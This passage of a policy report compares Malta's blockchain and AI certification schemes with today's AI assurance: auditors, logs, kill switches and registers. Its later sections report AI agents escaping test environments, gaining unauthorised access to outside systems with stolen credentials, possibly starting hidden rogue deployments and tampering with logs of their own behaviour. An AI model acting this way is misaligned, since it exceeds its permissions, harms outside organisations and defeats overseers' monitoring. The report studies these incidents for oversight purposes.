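Parliament gave the board some protection. Ministers and members of parliament could not sit on it. Board members had to disclose any interest in a decision and leave the meeting while the others discussed it. The minister could remove a member only on grounds listed in the Act, such as behaviour that cast doubt on the member's suitability, and had to make the removal public. But a term could be as short as one year, and a minister who disliked a member's decisions could choose not to renew it.

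None of this shows that the MDIA lowered its standards to please anyone. When it relaxed requirements for small companies, it consulted openly and called the result a sandbox rather than a certificate.

### What European reviewers found

In April 2025 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national financial regulators, decided to examine how the MFSA had licensed one unnamed crypto business. It published a summary of its findings on 10 July.

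Malta granted its first licences under MiCA, the EU's crypto law, on 27 January 2025, four weeks after the law began to apply to these businesses. The licences went to the exchanges OKX and Crypto.com, according to CoinGeek's *EU regulatory review criticizes Malta MiCA licensing process*. By July, Malta had granted five of the 39 licences in the EU, more than any country except Germany and the Netherlands. A business licensed in one member state can operate in all of them, so a small country can attract companies by approving them quickly, while most of the customers at risk live elsewhere.

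The reviewers gave the MFSA three ratings, which BusinessNow.mt reported:

| Area | Rating |
|---|---|
| Staff, expertise and organisation | Fully met expectations |
| Supervising the business after licensing | Largely met expectations |
| Deciding whether to grant the licence | Partially met expectations |

The reviewers concluded that the licensing process "should have been more thorough". A regulator has most power over a company that is still waiting for permission to trade, but the MFSA granted the licence before resolving material issues with the firm's business plan, conflicts of interest, governance, computer systems and controls against money laundering. According to Agence Europe's *ESMA identifies where Maltese regulator failed in issuing authorisation allowing cryptocurrency firms*, the reviewers found it unclear why the MFSA had not used the process to make the firm fix key deficiencies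 first.

The MFSA (2025) welcomed the review and said the findings confirmed that it was "largely meeting expectations" overall, but did not mention the lower rating for licensing. It attributed its efficiency to seven years of supervising crypto businesses under Malta's own law, which resembled MiCA. This reasonably explains some of the speed, since a regulator can decide faster about firms it already knows, but it doesn't explain why known problems remained open.

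Christopher Buttigieg, the MFSA's head of supervision, was more direct. He acknowledged the partial rating in an interview with BusinessNow.mt and set a deadline of the end of September for carrying out every recommendation, with the MFSA's internal auditors confirming that the work was complete. He also said that Malta had once had more than 180 registered crypto companies, only 13 of which obtained a licence. That is some evidence that the MFSA didn't approve everybody, but because many of the others left of their own accord, it is weak evidence of how strictly the MFSA judged those that stayed.

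The reviewers criticised the timing and depth of one decision and praised the MFSA's expertise. Their review does not establish regulatory capture, because haste or too much confidence in a familiar applicant could produce the same result as a wish to please the industry.

It also has limited bearing on the technology audits. The MFSA and the MDIA are separate authorities, and the MFSA had abolished the blockchain systems audit a year before it granted this licence. The reviewers did not assess any systems auditor's work. Their findings still matter because the auditors' reports went to the MFSA, which had to decide how to respond to them. If the regulator grants a licence despite a weakness that an auditor has accurately described, customers are still exposed to that weakness.

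ESMA advised every national regulator in the EU to look closely at applicants' computer systems, especially those that hold customers' assets, and to confirm that a firm could respond to a hack and block malicious transactions, according to Hogan Lovells' *MICA CASP authorisations*. In September 2025 the French, Austrian and Italian regulators asked for ESMA to supervise the largest crypto firms directly. Harneys' *European authorities advocate for a stronger MiCA framework* (2025) explains that they had noticed significant differences between countries. Direct supervision would take these decisions away from authorities whose governments compete for the firms' business.

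### An experiment on pollution auditors

The Maltese record cannot show how much it matters who hires the auditor, but there is good evidence from India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit. In the group studied, each factory hired a private firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney smoke, and sent a report to the state's pollution regulator.

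The formal safeguards were similar to Malta's. Audit teams needed relevant degrees, had to renew their approval every two years and could lose it for inaccurate reports. Gujarat also barred a firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row. Yet the auditors, the factories and the regulator all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (480 dollars) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

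The researchers studied 473 factories and randomly selected about half of them for a new arrangement:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund. In the first year the fee was 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
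- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned up to 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of factories that had hired their own auditors. The table shows the share of readings for particles in chimney smoke that fell just inside the legal limit, between 75 and 100 per cent of it.

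| | Auditors' readings | Engineers' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Factories that hired their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Factories with an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

In the first group, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit, while the engineers found that 59 per cent did. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors were inventing numbers, because the auditors' readings clustered just below the limit and the engineers' did not. If factories had cleaned their smoke just enough to comply, or a captured regulator had set the limit where most would narrowly pass, the engineers' readings would have clustered there too.

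Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of readings in this group falsely showed compliance. The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported more violations at the factories that had not hired them, so the improvement did not come simply from better firms joining the experiment.

The factories also became cleaner, though this result is less certain. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories with assigned auditors. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The estimate drops to 0.11 if the researchers cap the most extreme one per cent of readings, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This pattern fits the way the regulator enforced the limits,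 which gave the worst polluters the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator rarely threatened closure or cut off the power when a factory slightly exceeded a limit, but did so in more than 70 per cent of cases when a factory exceeded one tenfold.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers did not randomise that step. They argue that the parts depend on each other, because an auditor who faced no repeat visits could take the higher fee and still invent the readings, and factories would keep seeking out lenient auditors if auditors were not randomly assigned. The package cost about 1,300 dollars per factory, and the researchers tentatively estimate the benefits at 7,300 dollars.

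### Could the same remedies work for software?

The experiment supports barring companies from choosing or paying their own auditors, and having someone else repeat part of the auditors' work. Malta had taken some steps toward this. The MDIA could inspect an auditor's files, the MFSA could order a second audit from a different firm, and the MDIA planned to appoint the evaluators in its sandbox itself. But the draft audit rules did not commit the MDIA to rechecking any particular share of audits, whereas auditors in Gujarat knew that the engineers would repeat one reading in five.

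Random assignment also needs enough auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while Malta never seems to have had more than about five. Random assignment would still have stopped Maltese companies from choosing the most lenient auditor, but only while several remained on the register. A central fund might have kept more auditors registered by guaranteeing a fair fee, but it could not have created demand for audits.

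Software is easier to recheck than pollution in one respect. Waste water changes from day to day, but a second expert could use the hashes in a Maltese audit to confirm that the files were identical to the ones the first auditor saw. If the first auditor had wrongly approved the camera company's fourteen-day refund clock, the second expert could run the same code and find the error.

Much of an audit, however, depends on judgement. The engineers in Gujarat compared two measurements of the same pollutant, but two honest experts may disagree about whether a company screens its staff well enough. An auditor may also miss a flaw because of limited skill or bad luck. If the MDIA had cut an auditor's pay for every flaw that a colleague later found, auditors might have protected themselves by filling their reports with trivial warnings.

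Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal that would help with this, in which whoever employs the inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. With the camera company's agreement, the MDIA could have planted a known fault in the copy of the contract it sent for audit. An auditor who failed to report it would have had to explain why. This would test only for the kinds of fault someone thought to plant, but it would not depend on a second expert's opinion.

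Changing auditors often would also be expensive, because each new auditor needs time to learn a complicated system. For such cases, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year. They caution that their results may not apply to other sectors or countries. They measured only two years, and the effects might have faded later, for instance if the engineers had started colluding with the auditors.

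Finally, the factories in Gujarat cleaned up because the regulator had a record of punishing the worst offenders. In Malta, better-paid and more independent auditors would have achieved less if the authorities had still approved companies that hadn't yet fixed the faults listed in the report. ESMA found that the MFSA had done this in the case it reviewed.

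## What happened when Malta extended the scheme to AI?

Malta's government launched a certification programme for AI on 3 October 2019, less than five months after the MDIA approved its first auditor. Silvio Schembri presented it with a national AI strategy at the Delta Summit, a technology conference, according to the Government of Malta's *Launch of Malta's National AI Strategy and the first-world AI Certification programme* (2019). Galea (2019) reported in *MDIA taking leading role in software assurances as part of long-term strategy* that Stephen McCarthy told the same audience the MDIA had built its blockchain framework without a model to copy. The authority adapted its own blockchain rules for AI.

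It is less clear when the programme was ready for applicants. In October 2019 the MDIA was still consulting on its AI guidelines. Cihon and colleagues date the launch to summer 2020, and the legal notice that extended the scheme to critical systems came in October 2020.

The procedure stayed much the same, with a blueprint, a letter of intent and an audit by an approved firm. But a code review is less informative about AI, because a model can behave badly even if its programmers made no mistake. Ellul and colleagues give the example of a program trained to tell dog breeds apart. It may name a breed when shown a cat, because nobody trained it to check first whether the picture shows a dog. Their 2021 paper, written mostly by staff of the MDIA and KPMG, is the fullest account of how the MDIA dealt with this problem.

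### What counted as AI

The MDIA did not try to define AI. Software qualified if its logic rested on underlying datasets and it had at least one of four properties:

- It could use acquired knowledge flexibly to perform tasks or reach goals.
- It evolved, adapted or produced results by interpreting and processing data.
- Its logic relied on acquiring knowledge, learning, reasoning, solving problems or planning.
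- It could predict or estimate results for inputs it had not met before.

This test is very broad. A simple formula that estimates house prices from past sales would pass, since it uses data to make predictions about new houses. The breadth did little harm because the scheme was voluntary, so it only let more people apply. A compulsory scheme with the same test would have covered a lot of ordinary software.

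### The blueprint and the 63 controls

Suppose a small lender wants a certificate for a model that scores loan applicants from 0 to 100 and approves anyone who scores at least 60. The lender has to name the AI techniques it uses in its blueprint, along with how it tests the results and how it handles risks such as discriminatory patterns in its data. It also has to tell customers, in plain English, how accurate it expects the model to be and where its measures against bias fall short. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority's *AI-ITA Nomenclature* (2019), a guide to describing the technology, has a section on the system's boundaries, dependencies and interfaces.

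The lender also had to address 63 controls from Malta's ethical AI framework, *Malta: Towards Trustworthy AI*, which a government taskforce wrote in 2019. The controls cover staff training, data, testing, complaints and much else. The table shows how the lender might respond to four of them.

| Control | What it asks for | What the lender might show the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Records of where data came from, and monitoring for shifts in new data | The source of each batch of repayment records |
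| 18 | A way to tell whether the model makes too many wrong predictions | An error limit set in advance, with monthly results |
| 20 | A working definition of fairness and a way to measure it | A maximum gap between approval rates for men and women |
| 62 | A stop button, or a procedure for handing control to a person | A rehearsal in which staff switch the model off |

The taskforce called the controls "illustrative" and told organisations to use their own judgement. The MDIA was somewhat stricter, requiring applicants to show that they had considered every control and to justify leaving any out. But under many of the controls, an organisation need only "assess" or "consider" something, and few set a pass mark. Under Control 20, the definition of fairness should fit accepted definitions and anti-discrimination law, but the control doesn't specify how large a gap is acceptable. An auditor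 could confirm that the lender had chosen a limit and was measuring against it, but had little basis for rejecting a lax limit.

### A loan model that drifts into bias

The main technical addition was the harness, a program that monitors a system's inputs and outputs and acts when they cross limits declared in the blueprint. Applicants also had to state in the blueprint what the harness would do in that case. Those who thought a harness did not suit their system had to explain why and propose another way to contain it. Ellul and colleagues compare the idea to runtime verification, in which software checks another program while it runs. The harness is attractive for AI because it can stop a model from doing certain things without anyone having to know what the model has learnt.

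The forensic node, the secure log that blockchain systems already needed, now had to record inputs and outputs in real time, along with any data that could help explain how the system produced those outputs from the inputs. The technical administrator, whose role already included halting a system, now also had to be able to return it to an earlier model, so the operator had to keep regular snapshots.

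The lender's model retrains every month on new repayment records. When the MDIA certifies it in January, it approves 62 per cent of men and 60 per cent of women. The lender declares that this gap will not exceed ten percentage points over the latest 1,000 decisions. In March its staff start recording payment breaks agreed for maternity leave as missed payments. The model learns to associate gaps in employment with missed payments, and by June it approves 61 per cent of men but only 49 per cent of women.

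The harness detects a 12-point gap. As the blueprint specifies, it stops automatic refusals, sends new applications to a loan officer, alerts the administrator and records this in the log. An investigator takes one woman's application from the log and runs it through the snapshots. February's model gives her 64 points and June's gives her 52, but the difference disappears if the investigator removes a nine-month gap in her employment. The administrator restores February's model.

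This stops the harm, but the lender still has to reconsider the women it has refused since March. It also has to correct its records, or the model will learn the same thing again in the next round of training.

The harness worked here only because the lender had declared the right limit. If the lender had declared only that every score would fall between 0 and 100, the harness would not have detected the problem, because each score was valid on its own. Ellul and colleagues use a similar case, a learning system that becomes discriminatory, to explain the administrator's job, but they don't specify a measure of bias that would trigger the alarm.

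Several other faults would get past all three safeguards:

- The gap between men and women settles at nine points, just inside the limit.
- The model marks down immigrants, but the lender does not record where applicants were born.
- The model was biased from the start because it learnt from prejudiced loan officers, so there is no sound version to restore.
- The model refuses people who would have repaid. They never get a loan, so the log cannot show that the model was wrong about them.

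A good auditor might catch some of these problems before launch, for example by asking who is missing from the training data. But once the system is running, the safeguards mostly enforce limits that the applicant chose.

### The case for a voluntary scheme

Ellul and colleagues argued that governments should regulate activities rather than make certification compulsory for AI as such. For example, lenders discriminated long before they had computers, and in 1974 the United States Congress banned lending discrimination by sex or marital status, adding race, religion and age two years later. The law applies whether a clerk, a formula or a neural network makes the decision. A separate AI law would either duplicate it or leave a gap for lenders that used some other method.

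They also thought that many uses of AI need no regulation. A home system that learns when its owner sleeps in order to save energy is biased towards that owner, which is what the owner wants. The same software might run both that system and a dangerous one, so a rule for the software would apply to both. Finally, few people can examine AI, so Ellul and colleagues proposed that each country set up one technology regulator. The authorities for finance, health or transport could call on it when they decided to require an audit, as the MFSA had done for crypto businesses.

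The argument is persuasive for lending, which has its own laws and regulators. It is weaker where no regulator is responsible. Ellul and colleagues give the example of recommendation systems on large social media platforms, which look harmless but may affect society as a whole. They concede that their paper does not settle who should decide whether these systems need an audit. AI can also increase the scale of a familiar problem, because a biased model sold to twenty banks harms far more applicants than one prejudiced loan officer does.

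The designers also limited their framework to "narrow" systems, built for particular tasks, because AI that could match people across many fields did not yet exist. This was reasonable for a scheme that certified a system for a stated purpose. A lender, for example, can list in advance what its model should and shouldn't do. It is much harder to declare limits for an assistant that writes software, answers medical questions and drafts contracts, and such assistants are now among the most widely used AI systems. Cihon and colleagues were doubtful about certifying AI that reached or exceeded human level in many fields, since people might be powerless to correct it. They thought certification might have to happen during development instead.

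### Feasible, but apparently unused

Cihon and colleagues assessed Malta's programme alongside six others in 2021. They rated its feasibility high, but rated third-party certification of AI systems in general only medium. Malta already had a regulator dedicated to this work, with staff who could assess applications and approve auditors. They also liked that each certificate applied to one system in one use, and that the assessment covered the organisation and a responsible person as well as the software.

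Cihon and colleagues could rate only the scheme's design, because nobody had yet applied. They added that it remained to be seen whether the harness would work or whether customers would find the ethics disclosures useful.

There is no sign that any AI system obtained a certificate afterwards. The MDIA's progress page for the 2019 strategy, *Strategic Pillars & Enablers*, marks the legal and ethical measures, including the certification programme, as "Established". It mentions no certified system and still lists the programme's launch as due in October 2019. The same page gives the titles and grant amounts of four AI research projects, so the MDIA did publicise results when it had them.

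Malta's AI certification programme probably ended without certifying any systems. The OECD's *AI Certification Programme* (2025), a database entry supplied by Malta's national contact point in July 2025, gives the programme's status as "Inactive – initiative complete" and doesn't say how many systems it certified. The entry's labels are not very reliable, since it also classifies the programme as formal higher education. But the authority's accounts for 2021 and 2022 also suggest that the programme had few paying customers, if any.

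### What replaced it

The Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA) moved AI into the Technology Assessment Recognition Framework (TARF), its four-level replacement for the blockchain scheme. The framework was in place by 29 November 2023, the date of the MDIA's *TARF Administrative Fee Guidelines* (2023). According to the MDIA, only the top level leads to a certificate. The lowest level, a self-assessment, earns an "acknowledgment", and the two middle levels earn a "mark of credit".

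At least one AI project has received a mark of credit from the Malta Digital Innovation Authority (*Mark of Credit*, 2026). The authority gave it to Smart Utilities, a pilot project run by the ministry responsible for the environment and energy, after the project completed the sandbox. It recognised the project's work on data privacy and security, change management, organisational structures and alignment with the ethical AI framework. It found only "minor or non-critical" issues but did not say what they were. The mark lasts for a year and is not a licence or regulatory approval.

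This is much weaker evidence than the 2019 programme would have required. The letter refers to a technical expert's report "where applicable", so it is unclear whether an outside expert examined the system. The letter also doesn't state how accurate the system is. The applicant was part of the same government as the MDIA, and the MDIA had to monitor the 2019 strategy, which included a plan for an AI pilot in utilities. Still, the ethical framework has lasted longer than the programme that first used it.

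### From voluntary certificates to EU law

The MDIA now has a larger role in AI, under mandatory rules. Malta's *Artificial Intelligence Regulations, 2025* made it the country's lead authority for the EU AI Act. The MDIA checks whether AI systems on the market comply, acts as Malta's contact point and runs the national AI sandbox. The data protection commissioner supervises certain high-risk systems instead, including those used in law enforcement.

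The MDIA also designates notified bodies, the organisations that assess whether products meet EU requirements. Under the 2018 scheme, it vetted auditors itself. Now the National Accreditation Board assesses and monitors the candidates, and the MDIA can designate only those that meet the AI Act's conditions. Involving a second authority might make it harder to approve a weak assessor just to fill an empty register. Companies can appeal to the MDIA against a notified body's decision.

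The penalties are larger too. The highest fine proposed in 2018 was 10,000 euros. Under the 2025 regulations, a company can face a penalty of up to 350,000 euros or one per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the AI Act sets further penalties. For public bodies, the national limit is 50,000 euros, plus 50 euros for each day the breach continues.

The MDIA still promotes the technology it oversees. According to its *Annual Report & Financial Statements* for 2025, it devoted 2.5 million euros to AI initiatives that year and is leading the revision of the national AI strategy.

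The Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA) has had little time to use its new powers. In May 2026, Chambers' legal guide *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) found no publicly reported AI enforcement action or fine in Malta, but the MDIA's enforcement powers began only on 2 August. According to the MDIA's *Artificial Intelligence* page, the EU has postponed the main rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

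## Which features carry over to AI assurance today?

Malta's scheme had six features that an AI scheme might copy: approved assessors, a written claim to test against, protected logs, someone able to halt the system, a public register and a legal reason to be examined. Each now has at least a partial counterpart in AI, but these counterparts come from a mix of laws, standards and private agreements.

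### Who examines AI in late 2026

The EU AI Act has the most legal force, but it requires outside assessment for only some high-risk systems. As adopted in 2024, the Act treats credit scoring as high-risk. The lender whose model drifted into bias would have to manage risks, keep records and document how the model works, but it could assess the model itself. The Act requires an outside notified body mainly for some biometric systems, such as face recognition, and for AI in products that already need one, such as many medical devices. The EU has postponed the rules, so the lender's self-assessment is not due until December 2027.

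In 2025, the EU published a voluntary code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models. Companies that sign it agree to bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, covers the organisation. A certification body checks whether a company has assigned responsibilities, assessed its risks and set up procedures for developing or using AI. If the lender followed those procedures, it could hold this certificate even while its model turned down too many women.

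The British government has concentrated on the examiners. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) set out plans for a code of ethics and a skills framework for the profession, and an £11 million fund for new methods. The government also runs the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). AISI publishes findings but does not issue certificates.

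Private evaluators do much of the evaluation of frontier models, the most advanced ones. The best known is METR, an American nonprofit. Demand for such evaluators is about to grow, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have each promised the White House that they will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By the same date, they are to form internal teams to monitor safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

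### Approving the assessors

Malta vetted its auditors because applicants and customers could not easily tell a competent firm from an incompetent one. The EU vets notified bodies for the same reason. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, similarly sets out what bodies that certify AI management systems, and their auditors, need to know about AI.

Evaluators of frontier models generally need no such approval, so the companies set their own requirements. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic asked for expertise in assessing frontier models, including knowledge of how tests can go wrong, and for independence, which rules out owning shares in Anthropic. These criteria are sensible, but they were written by the company being evaluated, whereas the MDIA set the rules for registering auditors under its scheme.

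Two sets of accidents in 2026 suggest another criterion, the ability to run a test safely. A Maltese auditor could test a copy of a smart contract without endangering anyone. But when AISI tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, it deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer leaves internet access on.

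Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more cases, all in tests built by the same outside partner, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. An approval scheme based only on degrees and professional certificates, as much of Malta's was, could have approved both testers.

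Like Malta's technical experts, some frontier evaluators put their names to their work. For example, METR's October review of Anthropic lists its three contributors. Readers can look up their other work, though nobody has examined them the way the MDIA examined its experts.

The supply of assessors may be a bigger problem than their quality. Malta never had many auditors. METR has about 35 employees, according to *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), and it can't closely examine six of the world's largest AI developers at once. The White House published the six companies' deadline four weeks before it fell, so a company without an auditor may well hire one it already knows.

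The EU has had this problem with medical devices. Stricter rules took effect in 2021, but there were too few notified bodies to assess all the devices in time, so in 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to 2027 and 2028. The AI Act needs fewer outside assessments because most developers of stand-alone high-risk systems can assess their own systems. This eases the shortage of assessors, but it also leaves most of these systems without independent assessment.

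*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, outsiders test a model with limited time and access, much as evaluators already did. The highest would be strong enough for governments to rely on in a treaty. The levels would help readers tell a quick test from a deep investigation, since a model could be called "audited" after either.

An assurance level describes how thoroughly the auditor looked, but not whether the available methods can find the problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. An approving body can confirm that an evaluator is good at a method, but for some of the most important risks, nobody has yet shown which methods work.

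### What evaluators see and whom they depend on

On 20 October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk in July had probably been low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They thought the company's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

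The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Even this limited access was useful, because some examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have assumed. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR has since had much more access. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access", and on 5 November METR published a study of how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. This time, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions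 and tell readers what kinds of evidence were missing.

The October reviewers therefore saw little but could publish all of it. The November team saw far more but had to ask readers to trust its judgement. Maltese customers also had to trust their auditors, but a regulator received the full report, whereas Anthropic decides who sees the evidence it redacted from METR's report.

Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. It refuses cash from the companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges considers a form of payment. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access at any time, whereas a bank cannot deny access to its regulator.

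The last objection is the most serious, because it would apply to any evaluator in METR's position, however independent its staff. In Gujarat, auditors reported more honestly when the factories neither chose nor paid them. METR's refusal of cash addresses part of the payment problem, but Anthropic still chooses its evaluators. Still, METR has published criticism that a timid evaluator would have left out, and Anthropic did not use its veto. A harder test would be a finding that required Anthropic to delay a profitable release.

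Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. In July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 9 October OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why (Chan 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press).

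OpenAI said an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave few details. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. The researchers' letter said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also warned that the affair had discouraged open disagreement about safety at OpenAI.

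It is unclear from the published accounts who is right. A company can have good reasons to protect secrets, and an employee can breach a reasonable policy while trying to help an investigation. Other employees may now be more cautious with evaluators. A written agreement on what staff may share, made before the evaluator arrives, would better protect both sides. The consent form that Maltese applicants signed before an audit was a simple version of such an agreement.

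### A written claim to test against

The Maltese blueprint contained specific claims for the auditor to check, such as the camera company's promise of a refund. The AI Act requires similar documentation for high-risk systems, covering their purpose, accuracy and known limits. This works well for the lender, because an assessor can compare the model's declared error rate with its actual one.

For frontier models, the nearest thing to a blueprint is a report in which the developer argues that its models are safe enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides its argument about misalignment into eight numbered claims. The first is that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to act without being caught. Others cover the expected harm from known problems, the chance of unknown ones, and whether safeguards would limit the damage. The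 report also lists its limitations, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

Numbered claims let a reviewer accept one step and reject another. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Because the threshold was written down, METR could express a specific disagreement that outsiders could follow, rather than a vague worry about fast progress.

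Written claims also let readers see what changes under review. Customers of a Maltese company would probably never have learnt that it had rewritten its blueprint to satisfy an auditor. METR (2026) was more open in May, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report that the company planned to revise. It published one review of the original and another covering the expected changes, and explained how the two reviews differed.

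Most of these claims are still much harder to test than a refund. "Unlikely" and "low" have no agreed threshold, and two careful reviewers could judge the same evidence differently. Each company also chooses its own claims. Cotra worries that talk of auditing is premature because AI companies do not make structured, standardised statements about risk that anyone can cleanly verify.

A common set of claims would help. Regulators could, for instance, require every developer to state which dangerous tasks its model can perform, how it tested for them and what result would make it stop. Regulators would also have to set pass marks, which most of Malta's 63 AI controls lacked.

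### Protected logs

For AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, the counterpart of Malta's forensic node is a transcript of the model's instructions, reasoning and actions. The AI Act also requires high-risk systems to keep logs automatically.

Anthropic's search for security incidents shows how useful these records can be. In July 2026 it scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which a model had entered real systems without permission. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it found a batch the first scan had missed, and with it a fourth case, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found no further cases of similar severity.

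Without the transcripts, Anthropic might never have learnt of the January incident. But the record went unnoticed for months because the company had searched the wrong files, and it was found only because an outside evaluator was about to receive the transcripts. This is a good reason to give evaluators raw logs as well as summaries. It also matters who does the searching, because in the last scan a Claude model checked the work of other Claude models, and a weakness they shared could have hidden a problem.

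A second group can analyze the same transcripts and reach its own conclusions. After the accident in AISI's hacking test, Anthropic and AISI published separate analyses on the same day. Readers can compare them, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements.

Malta's forensic nodes had to be accessible to the authorities, but AI companies mostly hold their own logs and decide who reads them. A capable AI agent might also interfere with the records of its own behaviour, a risk that a simple smart contract did not pose. Rein (2026) argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that companies should protect logging tools as carefully as their most important security systems. Even an intact log may become less informative, since AISI's tests suggest that newer models are getting harder to monitor.

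### A person able to halt the system

Most commercial AI is easier to stop than a smart contract because it runs on computers that the developer or its customer controls. The AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system (in the lender's case, its staff) be able to interrupt it.

In spring 2026 METR examined whether AI companies could stop the agents working inside them. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR looked at the danger of a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one. But they could not have kept a large one hidden from an active investigation, or kept it running once the company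 made a serious effort to shut it down.

This finding is reassuring about the companies' ability to stop their agents at that time. But METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so the finding may not hold for December's models.

Stopping an agent also takes time. In an OpenAI incident that Rein cites, an agent found a way to reach a chatbot outside its permitted environment. The company's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended about two and a half hours after that. An agent can do a lot in that time, so a stop button is not enough unless someone has the authority to press it quickly.

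Malta's technical administrators answered to the MDIA as well as to the company. At an AI company, the person with the power to stop a model is usually an employee, and the company may lose money if the model stops. In September 2026, U.S. Senator John Kennedy planned to introduce a "kill switch" bill. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that neither his bill nor two others on AI had a timetable for a vote.

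No law can ensure that there is a way to stop every AI model. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download and run a copy. A developer who later withdraws the model cannot recall those copies. For blockchain systems that had no way to be stopped, the MDIA proposed to settle for a warning to users. A warning would be less adequate for a dangerous AI model, because the model could harm many people who never chose to use it.

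### A public register

A register lets a customer check whether a certificate is real and what it covers. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, developers must enter most stand-alone high-risk systems in an EU database, which is largely public. But a system can be registered without independent approval. If the lender assesses its own model, the entry will contain what the lender chose to report.

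METR's published reviews of Anthropic's reports are in some ways more informative. They state what information the reviewers worked from, whether the company could remove anything, and whether it did. The October review says that the team saw only a report, and the November study says that most of the best evidence is missing. These disclosures would belong in any register of AI assessments, along with the exact model version, the date and who paid for the work.

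There is little evidence yet on whether customers would consult such a register. The gaps in Malta's record show why a register should keep old entries. Later customers would want to know if an AI developer had lost its certificate or let it lapse, and researchers would need the record to find out whether certified systems had fewer accidents.

### A legal reason to be examined

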